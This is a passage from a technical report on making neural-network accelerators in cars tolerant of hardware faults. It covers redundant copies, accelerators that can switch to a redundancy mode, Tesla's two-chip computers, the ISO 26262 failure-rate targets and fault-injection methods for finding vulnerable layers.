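The accuracy lost by running copies of a smaller network is easy to overlook because it does not appear in the timing or power budget. The smaller network is also used on every frame, whereas hardware errors are rare. Suppose hardware errors corrupt one result in a billion, or about one every 28,000 hours of driving at ten frames a second. If the smaller network misses a pedestrian in one more frame per million, it adds a thousand wrong results for every one that the copies prevent.

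The comparison is crude, since some wrong results do more harm than others. A soft error usually lasts for one frame, and the tracking software may compensate for it. If the smaller network cannot recognise a pedestrian, it may miss them for many frames in a row, which makes the loss of accuracy worse than the count of wrong results suggests. A permanent fault can also last for many frames, and may corrupt far more than one result in a billion on the affected chip. Engineers should therefore test the smaller network on the same difficult scenes as the larger one before trading accuracy for redundancy.

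### The case for copying everything

With full redundancy, the engineer does not need to know where errors do harm. If two independent copies produce different outputs, an error has occurred, whether it began in the first layer or the last, in a multiplier or in the control logic. To justify the design, the engineer has to show that the copies fail independently and that the comparison works. Partial protection also requires evidence about the unprotected layers, which the engineer may have to collect again each time the manufacturer retrains the network. Tedeschi and colleagues make this objection to an earlier design that triplicated only the most sensitive layers. Its circuits were fixed according to an analysis of one network and could not adapt when the requirements changed.

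Separate chips also protect against the complete failure of one chip. If a chip loses power or stops responding, checks running on it can't help, but a second chip can keep driving the car or at least stop it. A complete failure is easier to handle than a silent error because the missing output shows which chip has failed.

Lin and colleagues doubt that cars need this much protection. They note that aircraft typically use triplication, but cars face smaller changes in temperature and air pressure, which makes rare events such as radiation-induced soft errors less likely. This argument is weaker for the manufacturing defects that Meta and Google found in their servers, which can cause errors without radiation. Full redundancy also cannot catch a network's own mistakes, because identical copies make the same ones. If one fails to recognise a cyclist, they all do. A later section covers such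 errors.

### Lockstep, staggering and diversity

Lockstep is the strictest way to run two copies. Two processor cores execute the same instructions on the same data, and a circuit compares their outputs at every clock cycle. The software can treat the pair as a single processor. Lockstep detects an error almost as soon as it leaves the core, so most of the time before the deadline remains for a response. Microcontrollers for brakes and steering commonly use lockstep.

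Lockstep works only if both cores do the same thing in every cycle. A GPU runs thousands of calculations in parallel, and their order depends partly on when data arrives from memory. Two healthy GPUs would soon fall out of step, and a cycle-by-cycle comparison would report errors that had not occurred. Engineers therefore compare GPU results at larger intervals, such as after a layer or at the end of the network.

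Two copies that run at exactly the same time are also vulnerable to a shared disturbance. If the supply voltage dips while both are performing the same multiplication, both may get the same wrong product, and the comparison will pass. If one copy runs a cycle or more behind the other, the dip hits them at different steps, so their errors are unlikely to match. This delay takes a small amount of extra storage to hold the later copy's inputs and the earlier copy's outputs.

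On a single GPU, delaying the second copy does not protect against permanent faults. Suppose the GPU distributes a layer's eight blocks of work over eight processing units, and unit 3 multiplies incorrectly. If the second copy uses the same distribution, block 3 goes to unit 3 again and both copies contain the same error. If the program shifts the distribution by one place, block 3 goes to unit 4 and comes out right, while block 2 goes to unit 3 and comes out wrong, so the copies differ in two blocks. The GPU's scheduler normally assigns blocks to units, so the programmer has to find a way to control the placement or at least check it.

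Even then, the copies share the scheduler, parts of the memory system, the clock and the power supply. Running them in parallel also saves little time if one copy already uses the whole GPU, though a later section shows how much of the GPU can be idle.

Diverse redundancy uses copies that differ in design, such as two types of chip or two versions of the software, so a design flaw in one is less likely to affect the other. But their outputs are also more likely to differ slightly when both are working correctly. If one copy calculates a confidence of 0.499 for a pedestrian and the other 0.501, and the software ignores anything below 0.5, only one copy reports the pedestrian, and the mismatch is mistaken for a hardware error. Comparing the confidences before this cut-off, with a small tolerance, avoids the false alarm, although a wider tolerance lets larger errors through.

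### Accelerators that run copies on demand

Two recent designs for AI accelerators, which are chips or parts of chips built for neural network arithmetic, can switch between working at full speed and running two copies of a computation. The designs add little chip area because the copies run on existing circuits.

Tedeschi and colleagues designed the Safe-NEureka accelerator for satellites, where one small computer may handle both collision avoidance and sorting images of the Earth. An error in collision avoidance could destroy the satellite, while an error in sorting images would do little harm. The accelerator can split its four-by-four grid of processing elements into two halves. In performance mode, the halves work on different parts of the image. In redundancy mode, both receive the same inputs, with the second half running one clock cycle behind the first, and a circuit compares their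 results before they go to memory. Software selects the mode between jobs.

Redundancy mode halves the number of useful processing elements, but it took only 70 to 90% longer than performance mode on single layers. The arithmetic took exactly twice as many cycles, while loading the inputs took the same number in both modes, because performance mode has to load the two halves one after the other. When Tedeschi and colleagues ran two small complete networks in a simulator, redundancy mode took 77.5% and 95% longer.

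Energy per layer rose by 88 to 123% compared with the original, unprotected accelerator. For the one layer with detailed figures, redundancy mode drew only 3% more power than performance mode, because all the processing elements are active in both modes. The energy rises mainly because the work takes longer. Redundancy mode therefore puts less load on the cooling system than a second chip, which would add heat continuously.

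The design needs 15% more area than the original accelerator. Much of the increase comes from the controller, the circuit that directs the others. Tedeschi and colleagues triplicated it because an error there can affect every processing element. The controller more than tripled in size but still takes up about a tenth of the accelerator.

The protection was tested with 100,000 simulated faults for each type of layer. In the unprotected accelerator, 6.5 to 7.6% of the faults led to a wrong result, compared with 0.20 to 0.25% in redundancy mode, a reduction of about 96%. Most of the remaining wrong results came from faults in the voting circuits and the error-correcting logic, which are not duplicated. The tests used single temporary faults, so they do not show how the accelerator would behave with a permanent one. A defect in one half could cause a mismatch on every attempt, and the accelerator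 would then keep retrying until the deadline had passed, so a car would need a limit on the number of retries.

For temporary faults, the retry is short and has a fixed length, which helps when there is a deadline. After a mismatch, Safe-NEureka repeats only the small section of the output it was working on. For a typical layer with 256 input channels, this takes less than 5 microseconds at the chip's speed of 500 megahertz. If the software had to restart the whole job instead, the delay would depend on how far the job had got. In simulation, restarting halved performance at about 2,000 faults a second, whereas the built-in retry did so only at about a million. No car will see such rates, but the comparison shows how much less time an engineer has to reserve for recovery when the hardware checks small pieces of work.

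*RedMulE-FT* (Wiese, Item and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a more general accelerator that multiplies matrices, or grids of numbers. In fault-tolerant mode, neighbouring rows of arithmetic units calculate the same result, which halves the speed. All rows receive the same weights, so a corrupted weight would affect both copies. Each unit therefore checks a parity bit when the weight arrives.

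Wiese and colleagues injected a million faults into each of three versions:

| Version | Extra area | Faults that led to a wrong result or a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | none | 7.08% |
| Data path protected | 2.3% | 0.65% |
| Data path and control protected | 25.2% | none observed |

The first 2.3% of added area removed about nine-tenths of the failures, and eliminating the rest took ten times as much area. Control circuits take up an unusually large share of the area in this small accelerator, so full protection should add a smaller percentage to a bigger one. The next section gives area figures for a commercial accelerator, the Ethos-U55.

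RedMulE-FT restarts the whole task after an error. An error at the very end doubles the running time, to about four times that of a single unprotected run. The fully protected version restarted after about 12.6% of the injected faults, although only 7.1% caused a failure in the unprotected version. Some restarts probably repeated work that would have come out right anyway. Any method that compares copies bit by bit has this problem, because it cannot distinguish a harmful error from one that a later layer would have masked.

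Neither accelerator would solve the timing problem in the example car. If its network slowed down by as much as the two that Tedeschi and colleagues tested, it would take 71 to 78 milliseconds, for a total of 116 to 123, and the car would still miss its deadline by at least 16 milliseconds. But changing modes between jobs could help with partial protection. With 15 milliseconds of slack, the car could use redundancy mode to protect layers that normally take 16 to 19 milliseconds to run, compared with 15 if it ran them twice. This assumes that a much larger car accelerator would save as much time, proportionally, as these small ones do.

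### Tesla's two-chip computer

Tesla has put two identical chips in its driving computers since HW3, which it launched in 2019. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that the pair was for redundancy. Each half of HW3 has its own processors, memory, storage and copy of the operating system, so that one half can take over if the other crashes. But Teslarati reported that Tesla ran only one half until a later software update started the full driving software on the other. The finding came from an owner, known online as green, who examines Tesla's software.

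The same person later reported the opposite change. According to Electrek (2024), green found that Tesla began running some new networks on HW3's second half in late 2023, and Electrek concluded that the computer no longer had any redundancy. Green's finding is one outsider's reading of the software and remains unconfirmed. Electrek's conclusion also goes further than the finding, because a chip running extra networks might still be able to drop them in an emergency and run a simpler program that stops the car.

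The report is plausible because HW3 was short of capacity. In April 2026, chief executive Elon Musk said that HW3 could not support driving without human supervision and called memory bandwidth "the choke point" (Electrek, *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory*, 2026). That December, he told shareholders that HW3 had only about an eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4 (also called HW4), when the design called for a third (IT之家, *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷*, 2026). The Chinese news report estimates that each HW3 chip gets about 28 gigabytes a second instead of the advertised 68. This shortage would explain why engineers wanted to use the second chip, though it does not prove that Tesla gave up redundancy.

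That could be a reasonable choice for a car with an attentive driver, who can take over if the computer fails. A better network may prevent more accidents than a second copy of a worse one. A car without a driver needs another way to stop safely if the computer fails.

Tesla described AI4 as fully redundant in a post on X on 20 February 2026, according to BASENOR's *Tesla AI4 Chip Explained*. According to TeslaMagz's summary of the design, two independent computers run the same tasks and continually check each other's results, and if one has an error, the other takes over immediately. Taking over is straightforward after a crash, but after a silent error the system needs further evidence of which computer is wrong, such as a self-test or a check that each result is physically plausible. The summary does not explain how Tesla resolves the problem when the two computers disagree.

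The two sides may not be fully independent either. Electrek reported that green examined an HW4 board and found it mostly symmetrical, with separate power connections. But cutting the power to one side also shut down a network switch and broke the link to the car's infotainment system. Losing that link doesn't necessarily affect the driving, but engineers should switch off each side in turn to look for shared parts like this.

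Tesla may face the same choice again as its networks grow. Electrek's *Tesla quietly starts shipping Model Y with new AI4.5 computer* (2026) describes a newer computer that may have three chips. Two of them could outvote a faulty third, or all three could run a larger network. Tesla has not announced which it intends. *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) reports Musk's November 2026 statement that Tesla's cars would stay on AI4 and that its next chip would go into robots. A car stays on the road for many years, and each software update can use up capacity that the designers had set aside for a second copy.

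### When full redundancy is affordable

On a single processor, full redundancy is affordable if

B + nC + r ≤ D

where *D* is the deadline, *B* the worst-case time for everything except the network, *C* the WCET of the network, *n* the number of copies and *r* the time for comparing results and responding. The processor's total utilisation must also stay below 100%, with some margin.

Slow machines can often meet both conditions. For example, a delivery robot that moves at 6 km/h, brakes at 2 m/s² and has to stop within 2 metres must engage its brakes within about 780 milliseconds, according to the stopping formula. If it captures a frame every 200 milliseconds and its brakes take 150 milliseconds to engage, about 430 milliseconds remain for computation. Three copies of the example network would finish in 165 milliseconds and keep the processor busy 60% of the time.

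Even a fast car can also have time to run a small network more than once. The example car could add a 4-millisecond network that detects only obstacles directly ahead and run it three times within the 15 milliseconds of slack, leaving 3 milliseconds for the vote. This would not protect the main network, but it would give the car a second, more reliable trigger for braking.

Full redundancy for a large network in a fast car requires separate chips. Each chip must hold the complete network, with room for several years of updates, and the car must have enough power and cooling for all of them. If there are only two chips, the car also needs a safe response for when their outputs differ and it has no time to resolve the mismatch. A robotaxi operator may accept these requirements more readily than the maker of a cheap private car, since a robotaxi has no driver to fall back on and earns money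 for more hours a day.

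## How rare undetected errors must be

Partial protection lets some errors through, so engineers need a limit on how many are acceptable. For cars, this limit usually comes from ISO 26262, an international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its target for the most dangerous failures is fewer than 10 FIT (failures in time), meaning fewer than 10 failures per billion hours of operation.

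### Integrity levels and their targets

ISO 26262 has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the level reflects the probability and severity of a failure. The level applies to a safety goal, such as "the car must brake for a pedestrian in its path". Airbags and antilock brakes are typical level D systems.

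The hardware targets are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018):

| Level | Failure rate | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no target | no target | no target |
| B | below 100 FIT | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| C | below 100 FIT | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| D | below 10 FIT | at least 99% | at least 90% |

The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's total fault rate that is either harmless or covered by a check. The latent-fault metric deals with faults that stay hidden. For example, a comparison circuit might get stuck signalling that two copies match, whatever their values. This does no harm until a second fault makes the copies differ, which could be years later. The longer a car runs without testing its checks, the more likely one has already failed. This is one reason ISO states the failure rate as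 an average over the car's operating life, a measure that reliability engineers did not commonly use, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018).

At level B, the targets are only recommendations, so *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) does not calculate the failure rate of a level B circuit that takes a majority vote among three channels. An engineer might want to calculate it anyway, because faults in a voting circuit can still cause wrong results, as they did in Safe-NEureka. Tedeschi and colleagues also found that fewer than 1% of the failures left in Safe-NEureka's redundancy mode were hangs, so almost all were silent.

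The 10 FIT are a total for everything that serves the safety goal. For emergency braking, that includes the cameras, the power supply and the brakes as well as the computer. As an exception, when several systems could each violate the same goal, up to ten of them may have 10 FIT each.

ISO cautions that the targets have no absolute significance and are mainly useful for comparing a new design with existing ones. A company could hardly confirm a rate of 10 FIT by driving. ISO accepts failure rates from field data at a confidence of 70% or more, which for 10 FIT would require about 120 million hours without a failure. A million cars driven for an hour a day would accumulate those hours in four months, but the company would also have to notice every silent error. In practice, engineers calculate the rate from the properties of the chip.

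The 2018 edition is still current, although ISO lists it as due for revision. A vote on the draft of its successor, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), opened on 14 October 2026 and runs for 12 weeks.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a separate document numbered ISO/PAS 8800, covers both random hardware errors in cars' AI systems and mistakes that a network makes on working hardware. It adapts ISO 26262 to AI but contains no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk, because the applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Instead, each manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that its system is safe. The numerical hardware targets therefore still come from ISO 26262. ISO is planning to revise ISO/PAS 8800 too, and in October 2026 it registered a project for a series of standards that includes ISO's *Road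 Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements.

### From raw faults to undetected errors

Most faults in a chip never affect the output, and checks catch some of those that do. The rate that counts towards the target is the product of three numbers:

residual failure rate = raw fault rate × share of faults that corrupt the output × share of those left undetected

Suppose a car's accelerator contains 4 megabytes of flip-flops, which are small storage cells similar to latches. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, use a raw rate of 50 FIT per megabyte for flip-flops made with 16-nanometre technology. In the two unprotected accelerators described in the previous section, about 7% of faults led to a wrong result. If the accelerator also has checks that catch 90% of such errors,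 the calculation is:

| Step | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw faults | 4 MB × 50 FIT per MB | 200 FIT |
| Faults that corrupt the output | 200 FIT × 7% | 14 FIT |
| Faults that also escape the checks | 14 FIT × 10% | 1.4 FIT |

Coverage is the share of errors that the checks catch, 90% here. The table assumes that the accelerator is always busy. A fault that occurs between inferences usually does no harm, so the true rate is lower if the accelerator is often idle.

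The share of faults that corrupt the output is the hardest of the three numbers to establish, because it depends on the network. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) compares networks on one simulated accelerator. On handwritten digits, faults were about a tenth as likely to change the answer of LeNet, a small convolutional network, as that of a simpler three-layer network. When LeNet classified photographs of objects, the probability rose more than tenfold. The paper attributes this to LeNet's lower accuracy on the photographs, 70.8% compared with 98.6% on the digits. That is plausible, since a smaller disturbance can change the answer of a less confident network, but the two tasks also differ in other ways.

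Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues, in *Selective Hardening of CNNs based on Layer Vulnerability Estimation*, found a similar spread on a GPU. About 4% of faults made the output unusable in PilotNet, which steers a car, compared with 36% in a network that recognises traffic signs. The definition of "unusable" partly explains the difference. A steering angle was usable if it was off by less than 5 degrees, whereas any change of class made the traffic-sign network's output unusable.

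### Sharing out the allowance

Suppose the designers give the whole chip 10 FIT and divide them among its parts by area. An accelerator that takes up 30% of the chip then gets 3 FIT. The coverage it needs is

1 − allowance ÷ rate of output-corrupting faults

which is 1 − 3/14, or 79%. If only 4% of the faults corrupted the output, as in PilotNet, 63% would be enough. At 36%, as in the traffic-sign network, the checks would have to catch 96%. An engineer who borrows this share from another network could therefore install far too much protection or far too little.

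The single-point fault metric can be stricter than the failure-rate limit. If the engineer applies the 99% required for level D to the accelerator's soft errors alone, at most 1% of the 200 FIT may be both harmful and undetected. This lowers the limit from 3 FIT to 2 and raises the necessary coverage to 86%. Better flip-flops would lower the failure rate but not the coverage this metric requires. Tyagi and colleagues put the raw rate at 10 FIT per megabyte for 7-nanometre technology, which would reduce the output-corrupting faults from 14 FIT to 2.8. The accelerator would then meet its 3 FIT limit without any checks, but it would still need 86% coverage to satisfy the metric, because the metric's limit falls in proportion to the raw rate.

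Both calculations count a fault as harmless if the network tolerates it. An assessor might object that whether a fault is tolerated depends on the network, which the manufacturer may replace with the next software update. If the assessor treated every fault as harmful, the checks would need 99% coverage.

Dividing the allowance by area is simple, but a small control circuit can cause more errors than a large block of memory. Designers can give more of the allowance to parts that are hard to protect, as long as the total stays within the limit. They also have to reserve some of it for permanent faults, which the example leaves out.

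### Failures per inference

Fault injection experiments usually give the probability of an error per inference, while the target is per hour. To convert the target, divide it by the number of inferences per hour:

failures per inference = FIT ÷ (10⁹ × inferences per hour)

At ten frames a second, the example car runs 36,000 inferences an hour, so 3 FIT correspond to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ failures per inference. A small network that takes 0.3 milliseconds per inference and runs without pause completes 12 million an hour, so 3 FIT correspond to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ failures per inference. The second figure is more than 300 times smaller, although the hardware is equally reliable.

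The earlier comparison of redundancy with accuracy used a rate of one wrong result in a billion. By the same conversion, that rate is 36,000 FIT, which is 3,600 times the level D target.

### From one car to a fleet

Europe had 268 million cars in 2019, according to Bolchini and colleagues. Suppose each had the accelerator from the example and drove for one hour a day:

| | Rate per car | Number across the fleet |
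|---|---|---|
| Raw faults | 200 FIT | 54 a day |
| Wrong outputs without checks | 14 FIT | 3.8 a day |
| Wrong outputs with 90% coverage | 1.4 FIT | one every 2.7 days |
| Level D limit | 10 FIT | 2.7 a day |

With the checks, one car would produce an undetected wrong output about once in 2 million years. Across the continent, such outputs would occur several times a week, though many would do no harm because they last for only one frame.

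Bolchini and colleagues make a similar calculation but get the units wrong. They start from two faults per trillion hours and arrive at one fault "per car" every 3.7 hours. At the rate they start from, a fleet of 268 million cars all running at once would have one fault about every 1,900 hours. A rate of 1 FIT, which is 500 times higher, would give one fault every 3.7 hours, but across the whole fleet, not per car.

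The starting figure also looks too low for a whole chip. Two faults per trillion hours is 0.002 FIT. At a raw rate of 50 FIT per megabyte, about 42 bytes of flip-flops would have that fault rate. The figure may have been a rate for a single bit.

### The Ethos-U55 study

Tyagi and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to the Ethos-U55, a small commercial accelerator that Arm designs for other companies to build into their chips. The accelerator comes in four sizes, with 32 to 256 multipliers. The researchers simulated its circuits running CifarNet and ResNet-18, which classify images, and Wav2Letter, which transcribes speech. For each network, they injected more than two million faults, one per run. They counted an error as silent corruption if it changed the top-ranked class or the accuracy of the transcript, and left out crashes because these are easier to detect.

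All four sizes met the target for levels B and C, but none met it for level D. The smallest had the lowest error rate, and Wav2Letter was the most vulnerable network on all four.

A circuit's size did not reliably indicate how much harm its faults did. The most vulnerable block was the traversal unit, which controls the order in which data moves through the multipliers. The activation unit has almost the same area but caused far fewer errors, because activation functions mask many of them. The accelerator seldom uses the block that fetches data from external memory, so that block was only about as vulnerable as the weight decoder, which prepares the weights for the multipliers and is half the size.

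The researchers then calculated the effect of duplicating a whole block or replacing its flip-flops with one of two hardened designs. A Quatro cell prevents 98% of bit flips, but it takes up 157% more area than a normal cell and does not stop voltage glitches that start in nearby logic and reach its input. A TSPC-DICE cell blocks such glitches and takes up only 46% more area, but it prevents just 75% of flips.

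Neither hardened design met the level D target by itself, although Quatro cells came very close at about 60% extra area for the accelerator. Duplication met the target only when almost every block was copied, which roughly doubled the area. Combining the two methods added the least area. For the smaller versions, this meant duplicating the traversal unit and the weight decoder and hardening the flip-flops elsewhere. The extra area is 38% in the paper's abstract, compared with 100% for lockstep, but the lowest figure in the results section is 53%, with no explanation there of the difference.

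The first 15% or so of extra area gave most of the improvement, bringing the error rate down to three times the limit. Reaching the limit took roughly another 30%. The largest version needed copies of five of its six blocks, so partial protection saved little there.

Two assumptions make these results optimistic. The calculation assumes that duplicated blocks have no undetected errors, but about 3% of the original failures remained in Safe-NEureka's redundancy mode. The raw fault rates also include only faults caused by alpha particles, not those caused by neutrons from cosmic rays.

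### Checking the study's limit

The level D limit in the study contains an inconsistency. Tyagi and colleagues allow 10 FIT for the whole chip and give the accelerator a part of this in proportion to its area. They put the smallest version at 12% of the area of a chip like Tesla's, which would entitle it to 1.2 FIT. The paper gives 0.12. With 12 million inferences an hour, the two figures lead to different limits:

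0.12 FIT ÷ (10⁹ × 12,000,000) = 10⁻¹⁷ failures per inference

1.2 FIT ÷ (10⁹ × 12,000,000) = 10⁻¹⁶ failures per inference

The paper uses 10⁻¹⁶, and its limits for the other three sizes also fit the larger allowance. The researchers most likely calculated with 1.2 FIT and forgot to multiply by 10 when they wrote the figure down. If so, the mistake doesn't affect their results.

If the intended figure was 0.12 FIT, every limit should be ten times stricter. The correct limit for levels B and C would then equal the one the paper uses for level D, which all four versions missed, so the unprotected accelerator would fail levels B and C as well. The mixed designs might fail level D, because the researchers chose them to meet the looser limit with as little area as possible. Meeting the stricter limit would probably take more duplication, which would reduce the saving over lockstep.

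The inference time of 0.3 milliseconds is also doubtful. The researchers describe it as the time of their slowest network, but ResNet-18 needs about 1.8 billion multiplications for an image of the usual size. With 32 multipliers running at 1 gigahertz, that takes at least 57 milliseconds. Unless the images were much smaller, the limit for this network should be about 190 times looser, and the accelerator might meet level D without any protection.

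The ranking of the blocks does not depend on the limit, so it is more reliable than the 38% figure. An engineer using the same method should measure the inference time on the actual chip and recalculate the limit for each network.

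## Finding the vulnerable layers and inputs

To protect only part of a network, an engineer has to know which parts turn hardware errors into wrong answers. The standard way to find out is fault injection, which means deliberately changing a value while the network is running and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers repeat this test thousands or millions of times to estimate how often an error changes the answer.

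### Running a fault-injection test

A typical test has five steps:

1. Choose a fault model, which defines what goes wrong. A common choice is to flip one bit in the output of one neuron.
2. Run the network on the test images without faults and store the answers.
3. Pick an image, a neuron and a bit at random, and run the network again with that bit flipped.
4. Compare the new answer with the stored one, and count a failure if they differ by more than the car can tolerate.
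5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then divide the number of failures by the number of injections.

The measured failure rate needs a margin of error. If a share *p* of *n* injections cause a failure, the true rate lies within about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*, with 95% confidence. For example, 96 failures in 9,600 injections give a rate of 1%, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points.

Testing every possible fault is rarely practical. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, cite more than 17 million runs, or months of computing, for ResNet-20, a small image classifier. *Statistical Fault Injection*, a paper from 2009, introduced a way to calculate how many random injections are enough:

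n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

Here *N* is the number of possible faults, *e* the margin of error, *p* the expected failure rate, and *t* a constant that equals 1.96 for 95% confidence. If *p* is unknown, the engineer can set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. With 17 million possible faults and a margin of one percentage point, *n* is 9,599. With infinitely many possible faults it would be 9,604, so a larger network would need almost the same sample size.

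A margin of one percentage point is too wide for rare failures, though. If the true rate is 1%, the estimate could be anything from 0 to 2%. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points takes about 38,000 injections. The margin applies only to the group sampled, so comparing 50 layers this precisely takes 38,000 injections in each, or 1.9 million in total. At 10 milliseconds per run, that takes a little over five hours.

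*TreeFI* (2026) needs fewer fault injections to estimate a network's vulnerability because it concentrates them on the ranges of values most likely to affect the estimate. On a network small enough to test exhaustively, its estimates stayed within the target error of one percentage point. The reduction in injections was greater for larger models.

### Where errors arise and how far they spread

Mahmoud and colleagues calculate the vulnerability of each part of a network as a product:

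vulnerability = chance that an error arises in the part × chance that it changes the final answer

The vulnerabilities of all the parts add up to that of the network. Fault injection measures the second factor. For the first, the researchers assume that ECC or parity protects the memory, so that errors arise in the arithmetic, in proportion to the number of multiplications. Two invented layers illustrate the result:

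| | Share of the network's operations | Chance that an error changes the answer | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 40% | 0.5% | 0.20% |
| Layer B | 5% | 3% | 0.15% |

Layer A contributes more wrong answers, but layer B is the better one to duplicate because copying it removes three-quarters as much vulnerability for an eighth of the operations. Under this assumption, the benefit per extra operation depends only on the second factor. Mahmoud and colleagues chose what to protect by the product, so their method may need more operations than necessary. The assumption also leaves out control circuits, which included the most vulnerable block in the Ethos-U55.

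Layers differ in the second factor partly because of what comes after them. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the early layers of their networks were generally more vulnerable, which they attribute to the way an early error can spread through many later calculations. Pooling can remove errors. Each max-pooling layer in the object detector YOLO discards three-quarters of the values it receives, often including the corrupted one. In *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor to evaluate object detection reliability in GPUs*, Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech (2018) found that vulnerability fell in the layers leading up to a pooling layer and rose again after it.

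The engineer also has to decide how finely to divide the network. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, has 53 convolutional layers, 26,560 feature maps and 11.1 million neurons. Testing every neuron would take far too long, and the results would not carry over well to new images, because an object activates different neurons when its position changes. A feature map covers all positions, so it behaves more consistently.

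Whole layers are the easiest unit to duplicate, since the program can call the layer twice. But in ResNet50, less than a third of the feature maps accounted for more than 76% of the vulnerability, and they were spread over many layers. Duplicating a whole layer therefore also duplicates many feature maps that hardly need protection. Testing feature maps individually takes a long time, though. At 38,000 injections per feature map, ResNet50 would need about a billion runs, which would take almost four months at 10 milliseconds per run.

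### Learning more from each injection

Most injected errors don't change the network's answer, so researchers learn little from them by only counting wrong answers. Mahmoud and colleagues instead measure how much each error changes the cross-entropy loss, which normally guides training. For a single image, this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct class.

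In the earlier example, the network is 83% confident that it sees a car, which gives a loss of 0.19. The error that lowers its confidence to 58% raises the loss to 0.54, and the one that makes it report a truck raises the loss to 2.21. These errors score 0 and 1 if we count wrong answers, but 0.36 and 2.02 if we measure the change in loss. The first error then also counts as evidence that the feature map is vulnerable, even though the network still reports a car.

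The researchers tested the idea on seven image classifiers that store neuron values as eight-bit integers. For a reference ranking, they injected errors 12,288 times into every feature map and counted the wrong answers. They then checked how few injections would reproduce that ranking to within 1%. For ResNet50, counting wrong answers took 3,584 injections per feature map, while measuring the loss took only 384, about nine times fewer. On average, using the loss reduced the number of injections by a factor of 3.2. VGG19 only came within 2.5% of its reference ranking, probably because its feature maps are so large that even the reference was imprecise.

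Engineers can rank the feature maps by the change in loss, but this change is not a probability, so they still have to count wrong answers in a separate, smaller test to calculate a failure rate in FIT.

### Duplicating feature maps and repeating doubtful inferences

Mahmoud and colleagues used the ranking to duplicate the most vulnerable feature maps. They compared this with their other method, repeating inferences with a close result, and also combined the two:

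| Method | Coverage | Extra operations, average | Extra operations, best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate feature maps | 90% | 62% | 29% (SqueezeNet) |
| Repeat doubtful inferences | 90% | 17% | 9% (ResNet50) |
| Both | 99.78% | 48% | 21% (ResNet50) |

Repeating only the vulnerable inferences adds little computation because a small share of inferences accounts for most of the harmful errors. When the two highest confidences were less than one percentage point apart, 11.9% of injected errors changed the answer, compared with less than 1% over all images. Selecting inferences by the highest confidence alone required 31% more operations to achieve the same coverage as selecting them by the gap between the top two.

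Either method alone needs almost 100% more operations to approach full coverage. The combination needs fewer because the feature maps only have to cover errors that the repeated inferences miss. The researchers chose the settings using 40,000 images, on which the combination caught every injected error that changed the answer. The 99.78% figure comes from another 10,000 images and 10 million new injections per network, so it is good evidence for classifiers of this kind.

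The 17% is misleading for a car with a deadline, because about one inference in six runs twice and takes twice as long, which the example car does not have time for. The share could also approach 100% on images unlike those in training, since the network would often be unsure. The rule would also miss an error that makes the network report a truck with 83% confidence, because the gap is then wide and no second run follows.

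The increase in operations can also overstate the increase in running time. If the two were proportional, the 62% increase in operations would add 25 milliseconds to the example network, 10 more than the available slack. But when the researchers ran the combined design on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles, the duplicated feature maps added only 1.6% to the average running time on the GPU and 7.7% on the main processor. The GPU could compute the extra feature maps in almost no additional time because parts of it would otherwise have been idle.

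This is encouraging for the example car, but the 1.6% increase excludes the repeated inferences, which provide part of the 99.78% coverage. It is also an average over 1,000 runs, so it doesn't show the effect on the WCET. A larger network or a busier GPU would leave fewer idle units, and on ResNet50 the increase was 4.6%.

### Duplicating layers in an object detector

An object detector needs a different definition of failure from a classifier. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected faults into YOLO while it was detecting pedestrians in street scenes. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the fault-free box by at least 50%. An error had a major impact if the network missed a pedestrian or if more than 10% of its detections were false. It had a minor impact if the network found every pedestrian but added a few false detections. Errors that only shifted a box slightly counted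 as tolerable.

To select layers for duplication, the researchers calculated a score for each:

score = instructions ÷ (execution time × vulnerability)

Here, vulnerability is the chance that a fault in the layer leads to a harmful error, the second factor in the formula from Mahmoud and colleagues. Execution time stands in for the first factor, since a layer that runs for longer is exposed to more faults. The number of instructions represents how much computation a copy adds. Copying a layer with a high score adds a lot of computation for the protection it provides, so the researchers left those layers out first.

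For faults in the outputs of instructions, accepting 10% of the errors reduced the overhead, measured by executed instructions, to 57%, and accepting 20% reduced it to 45%. For faults in registers, the small stores that hold values during a calculation, an overhead of 47% left 16% of the errors undetected.

The 57% overhead for 90% coverage is not directly comparable to the 62% that Mahmoud and colleagues needed with feature maps, because the two figures measure different things on different networks. The YOLO result is also less certain, because the researchers calculated it from the layer measurements and did not test a protected version of the network. They report at least 5,000 injections of each type. If they ran exactly 5,000 and spread them evenly over the network's 32 layers, each layer received about 156 of each type, and its measured vulnerability could be off by up to 8 percentage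 points. That precision is enough to separate very vulnerable layers from robust ones, but not to rank similar layers reliably.

### Predicting which inputs need protection

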